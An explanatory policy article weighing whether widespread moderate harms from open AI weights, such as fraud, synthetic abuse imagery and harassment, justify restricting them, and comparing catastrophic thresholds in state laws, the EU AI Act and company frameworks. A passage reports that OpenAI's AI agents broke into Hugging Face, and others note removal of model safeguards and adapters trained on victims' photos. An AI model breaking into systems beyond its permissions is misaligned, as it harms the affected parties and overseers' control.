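# Can Widespread Moderate Harms Justify Restricting Open AI Model Weights, or Only Catastrophic Ones?

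## Open weights and the question of which harms justify restricting them

Open weights are the parameters of an artificial intelligence (AI) model that a developer has published for anyone to download. People who download them can run the model on their own computers, alter it and share it without asking the developer. Companies, universities and hobbyists build on such models because they cost little and no supplier can switch them off. People who make sexual images of children also use them, partly for the same reasons. Governments, developers and researchers therefore disagree about when to stop, delay or set conditions on the publication of weights. Much of the disagreement is about whether many moderate harms to individuals can justify such restrictions, or only the risk of a catastrophe can.

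### Weights, services and downloads

A model's weights are numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, a program sets the weights by repeatedly running the model on a large body of text or images, measuring how far the output is from the data, and adjusting the weights slightly. OpenAI, an American AI company, trained GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion weights, to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). Its other abilities, such as summarising and rough translation, came from the same training. Training of this kind takes a great deal of computing power. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) singles out the weights as the component that others need to repurpose a model.

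An open-weight release discloses less than a fully open-source one, which also includes the training data and the code that produced the weights. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* places open-weight models between fully open-source and closed ones. The missing data and code matter a lot to a scientist who wants to reproduce a model, but hardly matter to someone who wants to misuse it, since the weights are enough for that.

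The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers. Customers use the model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release: fully closed, staged, hosted on a website, available through an API, downloadable, and fully open. For misuse, the most important difference is between API access and downloadable weights. A company that runs a service can watch for abuse, limit how fast a customer generates material, and close an account, but it can do none of this to a copy that someone has downloaded. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compared a model to a helper, saying that some companies control your dealings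 with the helper while others let you take it home. People can also remove the safeguards that developers build into downloadable models.

Not everyone who can download an open model can run it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from the American company Meta, needs at least eight specialised processors, at an upfront cost of about $200,000, although users can rent the hardware instead. A much smaller model derived from R1, an open model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, runs on a personal computer. Harms that depend on many ordinary offenders will tend to come from small models, whereas fears of catastrophe mainly concern the largest and most capable ones.

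Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new data so that it does a particular job. OpenAI gave the example of fine-tuning GPT-2 on Amazon reviews so that a user could generate a review with a chosen star rating. A shop might use this to study how customers write, and a fraudster might use it to post many fake complaints about a rival. An adapter achieves a similar effect with a small add-on file and leaves the original weights unchanged. In the common kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the model computes with W + BA, where W is a table of original weights and B and A are two much thinner tables that the user trains. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they hold 65,536, or 0.4 percent as many. Solaiman and colleagues count LoRA among the methods that make adaptation cheaper, with some possible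 loss of performance.

An adapter can specialise a general image model for one person's face, one drawing style, or abuse imagery, which covers non-consensual intimate imagery of adults (NCII) and child sexual abuse material (CSAM). An abuse-specialised model is a model or adapter made or altered mainly to produce such imagery. Its maker may have no connection to the developer of the base model, which makes it harder to decide whom a restriction should apply to.

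Open-weight models "come with no undo button", as Özcan and colleagues put it, because nobody can recall published weights. A company can correct a fault in its hosted service for every user at once, but releasing a corrected open model leaves the faulty copies in circulation. Licence terms help little. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it. People who disagree about policy agree that developers lose control of weights on release. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that more than 270 companies and organisations had joined by August 2026, opposes any prohibition of open weights but acknowledges this loss of control. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, which did not sign, makes the same observation.

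Publishing weights too soon is harder to correct than withholding them too long, because a developer cannot take back published weights. This gives some reason to wait when the danger is uncertain. However, users go without the model in the meantime, and the reason to wait weakens once somebody else publishes an equivalent.

### The range of restrictions

A weight restriction is any measure that prevents, delays, sets conditions on or punishes the publication or possession of model weights. The mildest kind requires developers to leave certain material out of the training data but lets them publish the weights as before. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, report evidence that such filtering withstands later tampering better than attempts to make a trained model forget. They add that it may work better against complex abilities, such as help with weapons,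 than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. If that pattern holds generally, filtering will be least effective against harms that require little skill.

Developers can restrict access further by gating a release, which means deciding who may download the weights, or by staging it, which means publishing smaller versions first or offering a hosted service before the download. Weights can leak under either approach. Stability AI opened its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 as a hosted model, with the weights to follow, and Solaiman records that the weights leaked 12 days later. She also notes that researchers with approved access can send the files to colleagues without it, but she still considers gating a useful barrier.

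Hosting sites can take a model down after publication. Hugging Face, the main repository for open models, held more than 200,000 text-generation models in 2025, so removing a model there makes it considerably harder to find. Removal does not affect copies people have already saved.

The strictest restriction on a developer is withholding, which means not publishing the weights at all. Some 2026 laws go further and make it a crime to make or possess tools for producing abuse imagery. These laws carry the heaviest penalties of any restriction, but they may cover few models, because a ban on abuse-specialised models leaves general ones available to everyone. Withholding a general model also keeps it from every honest user, so an argument that supports one of these restrictions may give no support to the other.

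### The staged release of GPT-2

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it withheld the full weights, training data and training code. It released only a small version, which MIT Technology Review put at 8 percent of the full size. OpenAI named four malicious uses it could imagine: misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, automated abuse or faked content on social media, and automated spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). These harms are diffuse. They consist of many separate incidents, each with a bounded number of victims and none a disaster for society by itself. OpenAI was concerned about cost and volume. A person can write a fake news story without help, but a machine that writes thousands for almost nothing lets a small group attempt more.

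OpenAI expected that other researchers could reproduce the model, but said it wanted to limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the implications. The decision was controversial, but some defended it. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* answered the comparison with Photoshop by arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

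In May OpenAI turned its refusal into what it called a staged release, in which it would publish a family of models gradually and take time after each step to study the effects. It published a version with 345 million parameters and shared the larger ones with selected partners. OpenAI reasoned that the new version carried more risk than the smallest one, but that many groups could already train something similar. It was in effect estimating the release's marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what would happen anyway.

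OpenAI released a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters in August. By then, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. There was also more evidence that GPT-2's text could deceive readers. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University found that 72 percent of one group of readers judged its articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real articles from the *New York Times*. The 72 percent figure partly reflects human selection, because a person had picked out some of the samples, as a disinformation team would.

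OpenAI released the full GPT-2 weights in November. Cornell researchers had asked people to rate the credibility of text from three sizes of the model, and the average scores out of ten were 6.07 for the medium version, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.91 for the largest. The final increase was only 0.19 points, compared with 0.65 for the previous one, and OpenAI cited this small gain as a reason to publish. Partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda, and OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 percent of the largest model's output, which the company thought too low to rely on alone. Still, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no actual cases. It acknowledged that it could not know of every threat and that determined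 people could build such models without its help.

A sceptic can read the delay in releasing GPT-2 as a false alarm, and a supporter can read it as a precaution that gave others time to prepare. We can't tell which is right, because nobody observed what would have followed a full release in February. Preventing harm also wasn't OpenAI's only motive. Although other developers had released larger models by November, OpenAI kept to its timetable, partly to give the field an example of staged release for more powerful systems. It also delayed only its own product, for nine months, which is far easier to defend than a government order that stops everyone from publishing. With those qualifications, GPT-2 is a case in which a developer restricted weights because of diffuse harm alone.

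### The two positions

On one view, diffuse harms can justify restricting weights. A person who loses their savings to fraud, or finds a fabricated nude image of themselves circulating at school, suffers a real injury, and if a release leads to enough such injuries, together they can outweigh its public benefits. Supporters of this view need not think that most open models do more harm than good. They ask that any restriction be proportionate, meaning that it serves a legitimate aim, works, is no stricter than needed, and prevents more harm than it causes. They can also argue that restricting weights only to prevent catastrophes would leave out the harms for which the evidence is strongest. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated CSAM, whereas Özcan and colleagues, who want stricter release decisions, grant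 that nobody has yet witnessed widespread catastrophic misuse of open models.

On the opposing view, weights should be restricted, and especially withheld, only to address the risk of catastrophe. Fraud and harassment are already crimes, and the state can pursue both the offenders and the services that spread or profit from misuse, an approach known as use-based regulation. Withholding weights burdens every user to hinder a few, many of whom can turn to another model or an older tool. A catastrophe differs because a single offender may be enough to cause it and prosecution afterwards cannot repair the damage. Amodei comes close to this position. He calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and wants mandatory tests of sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks (the last being the danger that a model acts against its developers'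 intentions). DeepSeek now requires its ethics committee's approval for the open release of its more capable models, according to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026). The signatories of the Microsoft letter ask for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", wording that, perhaps unintentionally, fits abuse imagery better than catastrophes that remain forecasts.

The disagreement comes down to five premises:

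- Size: how much harm fraud, abuse imagery, spam and harassment do in total, and how reliably anyone can count it.
- Addition: whether harms to different people form a sum that can outweigh other claims, or whether no number of moderate losses equals a disaster.
- Causation: how much of the harm a particular release adds, given the models and tools that offenders already have.
- Cost: what a restriction takes away from research, competition, security work and ordinary use.
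- Alternatives: whether rules on use, or milder conditions on release, would prevent most of the same harm at a lower price.

To restrict a given release for its diffuse harms, a regulator needs a favourable answer on all five points for that release. The view that only catastrophe can ever justify a restriction carries a much heavier burden of proof, because it requires at least one unfavourable answer for every release and every kind of restriction, including a narrow ban on abuse-specialised models. Many who express this view may mean only that the five answers are seldom all favourable for general-purpose models. Whether that weaker claim is true depends largely on evidence about victims, offenders and the tools offenders use.

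## What diffuse harms are and how large they have become

The case for restricting weights because of diffuse harms depends partly on how large those harms are, which depends on what counts as one harm. A diffuse harm is made up of separate incidents, usually caused by many people who mostly have no connection to one another. Each incident causes a limited loss, and the incidents happen continuously rather than on a single date. For example, a fraudster empties a pensioner's account and a teenager shares a fake nude of a classmate, and stopping one of them does nothing to stop the other.

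Real cases fit the description of diffuse harm to varying degrees. In South Korea in 2024, people used coordinated networks on the messaging app Telegram to circulate thousands of sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people) across more than 200 schools, universities and even the military, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026). The foundation is a British charity that finds sexual imagery of children online and works to remove it. The offenders were connected, but each image still had its own victim. Automation may also reduce the number of offenders even as the number of incidents rises. For policy, the most important feature of diffuse harms is probably that they are continuous, because a government can count a continuous harm, try a remedy and change it if it fails, which it cannot do with a disaster that happens once.

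Diffuse harms can be severe for the individuals they affect. The foundation describes a woman it calls Olivia, whose abuser recorded what he did to her when she was between three and eight years old. She is now in her twenties, and offenders have used those recordings to train adapters that anyone can download to make new images of her.

Total losses don't distinguish diffuse harm from catastrophe either. Americans reported losing about $20.9 billion to internet crime in 2025, which is comparable to the damage from a severe hurricane. But a hurricane strikes one region at once and can overwhelm its hospitals and insurers, while the internet losses were spread over a year and reported in about a million separate complaints.

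Slow damage to institutions is another kind of diffuse harm, one that nobody can divide into separate incidents. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) describes a "deepfake defence", in which offenders claim that genuine evidence against them is AI-generated. Even if every such claim fails, courts may become slower to believe real recordings. Incident counts leave out this loss of trust because no individual can file a complaint about it.

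### Fraud

The best-known figure for AI-related fraud comes from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects complaints from the public. Its report on 2025 was the first to count AI separately, so the figure cannot show a trend. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, IC3 received 22,364 complaints that referred to AI, with losses of more than $893 million. It received 1,008,597 complaints in all, with losses of $20.877 billion. AI therefore featured in 2.2 percent of complaints and 4.3 percent of losses. The AI-related losses were close to the $929 million that IC3 recorded for romance scams.

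The average loss in an AI-related complaint was about $40,000, barely more than the average of about $39,000 for cyber-enabled fraud. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports approximately 453,000 complaints of cyber-enabled fraud, with losses of more than $17.7 billion. The average for all complaints was only $20,700, but that average includes many complaints that are not about fraud. If AI adds to fraud, it may do so mainly by increasing the number of attempts or the share that succeed, and complaint data cannot measure either.

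iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reported that investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses. In a typical long-running scam, the fraudster spends weeks gaining someone's trust and then persuades them to put money into a fake scheme. A language model can write fluent messages to many targets at once, which cuts the labour that used to limit this kind of fraud. Other tools can imitate a face or a voice, so a fraudster can pose as a grandchild who urgently needs bail money. ASIS International, a professional body for security managers, relays the FBI's warning that lifelike fakes are hardest to detect when the fraudster makes the victim panic.

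Older people lose the most, at least across internet crime as a whole. Americans aged 60 and over reported losses of $7.7 billion in 2025, compared with $4.6 billion for people in their thirties and forties, according to AARP, an organisation for older Americans. Retired people also have fewer years to earn the money back. Victims of cryptocurrency scams often cannot recover their money, and trying to do so exposes them to further fraud. ASIS International reports more than 10,500 complaints about people who posed as lawyers or officials and offered to retrieve lost funds. These recovery scams cost victims an estimated $1.4 billion, more than the losses from all complaints that mentioned AI.

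The $893 million measures what people lost in cases where AI came up, and the loss that AI actually caused could be considerably higher or lower. The FBI has said that the figure may be too low, because victims who are fooled by a good fake don't know to mention AI. AARP adds that much fraud goes unreported. But the figure may be too high if it includes cases where a swindler used AI only as a selling point, such as by claiming to sell an AI trading system. It also cannot be split between open and closed models, because a person who hears a cloned voice on the telephone can hardly know what software produced it.

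### Abuse imagery

Counting victims is harder for abuse imagery than for fraud because the law defines non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and child sexual abuse material (CSAM) differently. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) explains that NCII must show a real, identifiable adult who has not consented, while some definitions of CSAM include wholly synthetic children. One image may therefore have several victims, or none that anyone can name, even if the model that produced it was trained on photographs of real abuse.

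The most widely quoted statistic is a 26,385 percent rise in AI-generated CSAM videos, from 13 found by Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) analysts in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. The percentage is correct but not very informative, because the starting number was so small. In January 2026, the IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026) reported 3,440 videos and a rise of 26,362 percent, so three more videos added 23 percentage points. If analysts had found 26 videos in 2024 instead of 13, the rise would have been about 13,142 percent. The absolute number is more useful, and it amounts to about 5 percent of the 63,682 criminal videos in the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos*.

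Still images followed a different path:

| Items assessed as realistic AI-generated CSAM | 2024 | 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still images | about 6,990 | 4,586 | 6,310 |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | not included |
| Total | about 7,010 | 8,029 | not included |

The 2024 figure for images is the two-year total of 15,036 in the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* minus the other counts. The 2026 figure comes from Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). Still images fell by about a third in 2025, while the total rose by only about 14 percent. The foundation suggests that offenders may have moved from images to video as developers released open video models. In the first half of 2026, analysts found more still images than in all of 2025.

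It is unclear how much of this change reflects what offenders did and how much reflects detection. The foundation cautions that its totals depend on where analysts look and what the public reports. The items found in 2024 came from 193 reports, or about 36 per report, and those found in 2025 came from 491, or about 16 per report. A single large collection can shift a year's total, so the fall of a third in still images may not reflect a drop in offending. The jump in videos is too large to dismiss this way, and it fits what analysts saw. In the first examples, from early 2024, offenders had pasted a known victim's face onto adult pornography. By the end of 2025, they were making films with several characters and scenes, some with children's voices.

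The videos were also severe. Analysts placed 65 percent of them in Category A, the gravest class in British practice, which covers penetration and sadism, compared with 43 percent of other criminal videos. Recent still images were less severe. Metro's *AI-kinderporno wordt een steeds groter probleem* (2026), a Dutch news report, gives figures for the first half of 2026 in which 88 percent of the images were in Category C, the least severe class, and only 350, under 6 percent, were in Category A, compared with 23 percent in 2025. The report still describes the imagery as increasingly severe, a claim that is well supported for video but not for recent still images.

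AI-generated images made up 1 percent of the 449,298 images counted in the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* for 2025. The foundation warns against counting each image as a different child. Some children appear repeatedly and some creators make large sets of one child, so the number of children affected could be far smaller than the number of images found. The total number of images in existence is almost certainly larger than the number found, because the foundation's analysts cannot see what offenders keep on their own devices or share through encrypted networks.

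American figures are much larger and harder to interpret. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, where technology companies and the public report suspected child exploitation. Reports connected with generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. But Amazon's AI services submitted 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, and these contained no information that investigators could act on. According to Bloomberg, as cited by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, an earlier batch of 380,000 reports came from Amazon scanning data intended for training its models and finding copies of known abuse images. None of the reported files was AI-generated.

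Without Amazon's submissions, there were still about 400,000 reports, roughly six times the 2024 total. Of these, more than 12,000 concerned CSAM that companies had found in training data, more than 30,000 concerned attempts to generate CSAM, and only a little over 7,000 concerned users who had generated or possessed AI-made CSAM. The figure of 1.5 million is therefore far from an accurate count of AI-generated images or of children harmed by them.

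Reports from children themselves come closer to a count of victims. British under-18s can use a service called Report Remove to have sexual images of themselves blocked online. In 2025, 397 reports included images that the child believed someone had faked, and 420 did in the first six months of 2026, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026). Each of these reports comes from a child who has seen such an image or fears its spread, though some of the fakes may have been made with ordinary editing software. Children have been able to mark images as faked only since 2025, so part of the rise may reflect growing use of the option. Many victims will never have heard of the service.

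Harm to adults is usually measured by website traffic. Mai and colleagues cite an earlier report that websites that turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude receive more than 40 million unique visitors a month. This is not a count of victims, since some visitors make no images, others make images of many people, and one person using two devices may count as two visitors. Still, the figure shows that demand extends well beyond a small criminal subculture. Mai and colleagues also cite a count of 35,000 downloadable model variants capable of producing intimate images of people without their consent, which measures the supply of tools rather than how often people use them.

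AI has reduced the skill needed to make child sexual abuse images, though unevenly. According to the Internet Watch Foundation, an offender can train an adapter on 20 to 30 photographs of a child in as little as 15 minutes, using an ordinary computer. Some websites need only one photograph. Yet the foundation's analysts report that many of the images they see come from elaborate methods that take months to master. Both can be true if a few skilled people make tools that many others use. In December 2025, analysts found 202 models on one dark web forum, some of them trained to reproduce known victims.

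Removing an image rarely repairs the damage, since copies survive elsewhere. Platforms block known CSAM by checking each file's digital fingerprint, called a hash, against a list. This check misses newly generated images until somebody identifies them.

The evidence on psychological harm mostly concerns photographs. In a 2017 survey by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, nearly 70 percent of survivors constantly feared that someone who had seen their images would recognise them, and 30 percent said this had already happened. The survey did not test whether convincing fakes cause similar fear, but they probably do, because a stranger who recognises the face won't know that the scene is invented.

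The foundation also argues that synthetic CSAM raises the risk of physical abuse. It cites a survey by Protect Children Finland in which 37 percent of 5,171 respondents said they had sought direct contact with children after viewing CSAM. The respondents were dark web users who chose to answer, and many may have wanted contact before they saw any images. The survey therefore cannot establish that the images led them to seek contact, let alone that synthetic images would.

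Synthetic images of child abuse also hinder police. In Tech Brew's *Are open-source AI models worth the risk?*, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University explained that officers trying to rescue abused children cannot tell which images show real victims. Synthetic material makes up 1 percent of the images that the Internet Watch Foundation acts on, which is not yet enough to overwhelm investigators. But even a few convincing fakes can take up hours that officers would otherwise spend looking for a child.

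### Spam and harassment

Spam harms most recipients very little and a few of them a lot. If someone sends ten million messages, each takes two seconds to delete, and one recipient in 10,000 falls for the scam, then recipients spend about 5,600 hours deleting messages and 1,000 people lose money or a password. AI makes it easier to vary and personalize each message, which makes spam harder to filter and more persuasive. The losses of those 1,000 people already count as fraud, so adding a total for spam to the FBI's figures would count them twice. Lost time and the cost of filtering are the remaining harms, and neither leads to a police complaint. Phishing and spoofing were among the most common complaints to IC3 in 2025, but those totals do not show how many of the messages AI wrote.

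Harassment can do far more damage to each victim. The Internet Watch Foundation describes a Spanish case in which 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward after classmates and others used an app to make fake nudes of them. Investigators linked 11 boys to making or circulating the images. The case involves both harassment and abuse imagery. Teenagers also made up more than 80 percent of the people arrested over the South Korean deepfakes. Victims often know these offenders and may have to see them at school the next day, and their humiliation persists even if the images are deleted.

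Counts of CSAM reflect some of this harassment, but they leave out insults, threats and impersonation in text. IC3 ranks crimes by financial loss, so its rankings capture little of the abuse that costs victims no money. A UK Safer Internet Centre survey found in 2026 that 60 percent of young people worried about someone using AI to make inappropriate images of them. That fear is itself a harm, but the survey result doesn't show how often the abuse happens.

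These harms are also hard to attribute. Bommasani pointed out that observers of election interference, for example, can often see misuse without knowing who is behind it or whether AI was involved. Large numbers of abusive messages from anonymous accounts raise the same problem. Nobody can infer the scale of AI-written spam or harassment from the totals for fraud and abuse imagery, so an argument for restricting language models because of those harms needs separate evidence.

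### Moderate for whom?

People often call all these harms moderate, which can describe the effect on society, the size of an incident or the effect on a victim. The FBI counted $893 million in losses from AI-related fraud in 2025, a moderate amount for American society at roughly $2.60 for each of about 340 million people. The average loss per incident was about $40,000, which a wealthy investor might absorb but a pensioner might never recover from.

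"Moderate" is plainly the wrong word for what victims of abuse imagery suffer. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk on making such models safer, Stephen Casper identified intimate deepfakes, including those of children, as one of the first areas in which AI was having "truly widespread and truly devastating" effects. It is hard to verify from counts of images, reports and website visits that the effects are widespread, but a single case like Olivia's is enough to show that they can be devastating.

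Someone can accept all this and still hold that only catastrophes justify withholding weights, since a society can function while some of its members suffer terribly. But because diffuse harms do hurt some people badly, that person would have to explain why a thousand lives ruined one at a time should be treated differently from a thousand ruined at once. The answer depends partly on whether harms to separate people add up.

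## What a catastrophic threshold is and why rules use one

Several laws and company policies for the most capable AI models use a catastrophic threshold, a stated level of harm or dangerous capability at which stricter duties begin. The level is usually mass death or a very large financial loss. These rules treat harm that ruins a thousand lives at once differently from separate harms that ruin the same number one at a time. Legislators and companies have set the threshold at very different levels, and crossing it does not always stop anyone from publishing weights.

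### Definitions in law and company policy

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident. Either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or property damage and losses exceed $1 billion. The model must also do at least one of the following:

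- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A developer cannot count casualties before a release, so the legislature based developers' duties on training computation and revenue. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Anyone who develops such a model must publish basic information about it. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments when it deploys a model. Letting other people modify and copy a model counts as deploying it, so these duties also apply to open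 weights.

Under SB 53, however, a developer that finds a catastrophic risk can still release the weights if its own framework allows this and it does not mislead the public. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual independent audits from 2030, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The enacted text requires large developers only to describe how they use outside assessors.

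The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in 2026, has the same figures, single-incident clause and list of conduct, and takes effect in January 2027. A fall in the value of shares does not count towards the $1 billion. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of its yearly revenue. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the law also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That ban would not cover a false claim about how rarely people use a model for fraud, though other laws might.

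OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a far higher bar. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Even $200 billion, about the lowest sum that fits this wording, is 200 times California's figure. OpenAI says it chose a high bar so that the gravest risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its wider safety work covers many lesser harms. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the framework covers a capability only if its danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. Fraud is plausible and partly measurable, but would probably fail on severity and novelty.

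OpenAI announced this version of the framework in April 2025, in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by August 2026 the company was rewriting the framework, after its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face. In September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its new model Astra was the first to reach the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity, and it still referred readers to the 2025 version.

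### The single-incident clause

Suppose 1,000 unconnected fraudsters download the same open model, and each uses it to steal $2 million. Together they steal $2 billion, twice the $1 billion threshold in the two state laws. But the risk of these frauds is not catastrophic under those laws, because each fraud is a separate incident and none exceeds $1 billion. A single cyberattack that cost $1.1 billion would qualify if the model carried it out without meaningful human oversight.

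The 1,000 frauds would probably fail another condition too. Theft by false pretense counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and a fraudster who picks the targets and reads the replies is overseeing it. This condition will exclude fewer frauds as AI agents become able to run a scam from the first message to the payment. One criminal might then use an agent to defraud 30,000 people of $40,000 each over a weekend, for a total of $1.2 billion. Neither law defines "incident", so a court would have to decide whether this was one incident or 30,000.

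An earlier draft of SB 53 would have made the answer clearer. It referred to a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, and a campaign run by one person would fit that description. The legislature halved the draft's casualty threshold of more than 100 people but dropped the words that would have let a court add up connected offences. Neither wording covers offenders who act independently, as most of those behind diffuse harm do.

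Abuse imagery falls outside the definition because making a sexual image of someone is not on the list of conduct, however many victims a single offender has. Blackmail with such an image could count as extortion, but only if the model acted without oversight and the incident also met one of the two numerical thresholds. It is unclear whether psychological trauma would count as a serious injury towards the threshold of 50, because neither law defines the term. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) interprets SB 53 as a law about catastrophe that does not address issues such as misinformation and privacy.

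The state laws also exclude risks from information that people can find in a similar form outside foundation models, which are large general-purpose models. This amounts to a limited test of marginal risk, because a developer can argue that a library book contains the same instructions but not that a rival's foundation model would have supplied them.

### Systemic risk in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses a broader concept, systemic risk. It defines this as a risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale. The impact may come from the models' reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A thousand frauds could count together under this definition, and so could thousands of sexual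 deepfakes, which violate the fundamental rights of the people they show.

| Rule | People harmed | Financial loss | Single incident required |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | more than 50 dead or seriously injured | more than $1 billion | yes |
| New York, RAISE Act | more than 50 dead or seriously injured | more than $1 billion | yes |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | thousands dead or gravely injured | hundreds of billions of dollars | not in the definition |
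| EU, AI Act | no figure | no figure | no |

Even so, much diffuse harm would fall outside the European definition, which covers only risks specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. An image generator that runs on an ordinary computer, with an adapter trained on 30 photographs, is unlikely to come close to that threshold.

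The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the Act, is more specific. Developers who sign its safety chapter must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Manipulation comes closest to a diffuse harm, since a model that is very good at deceiving people would be useful to fraudsters. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, starting from the Act's broad categories, and the Code's appendix appears to mention both CSAM and NCII among its examples. A developer must therefore fully assess the four specified risks, but it can consider abuse imagery and conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind.

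The *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample company policy on the website of the AI evaluation organisation METR, illustrates how developers might apply the European rules. It starts from risks to public health and public safety. It requires a company to protect unreleased weights only if the model is at least as capable as some open-weight model, presumably because a thief would gain little from stealing a weaker one.

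OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices fit both SB 53 and the European Code. Its definition of systemic risk includes "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm", which is close to California's wording. A company that must satisfy both sets of rules has an obvious reason to build one process around the risks that both cover, which are the catastrophic ones. If other developers do the same, the breadth of the European definition may make little difference in practice.

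### Two company rules for releasing weights

The state laws let developers decide whether to publish weights, so companies' own rules matter a great deal. In 2025 OpenAI delayed gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, for extra safety tests, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*. The company fine-tuned the model under controlled conditions to perform malicious tasks and compared the altered version with existing models. It concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous and released it. Testing an altered version was sensible, because people have since published hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its safeguards.

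The tests that informed the decision covered biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's researchers reported that even the altered model was less capable in these fields than o3, a closed model that the company had rated below its High danger level in both. They also found that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available in open models. The comparison with o3 is less reassuring because OpenAI could monitor how people used o3, but it can't monitor copies of gpt-oss that people run themselves.

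Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI measured the danger against "a moving target" and made the decision without outside oversight. The target moves because each release becomes part of the comparison for the next. If each new model is allowed to be 5 percent more dangerous than the best one already available, 15 releases in a row could roughly double the danger. DeepSeek and the Chinese company Alibaba published open models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss's release, without presenting comparable tests.

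DeepSeek has since adopted a more formal rule. In December 2026 it published a summary of its policy on systemic risk, which sorts models into three levels. The Chinese technology site ITHome describes them as follows:

| Level | Capability of the model | Conditions for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | below the strongest open-weight model | DeepSeek may publish |
| L2 | equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | red-line analysis, strict risk mitigation, explicit approval and tests without safeguards; DeepSeek must also consider a staged release |
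| L3 | at or above the global frontier | red-line analysis and a documented, sufficient safety margin; otherwise DeepSeek must not publish |

Clubic's *Craintes sur l'IA*, a French news report that draws on Reuters, lists four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control. These closely match the four in the European Code. The policy is a considerable change for DeepSeek, which had published nearly all its large models.

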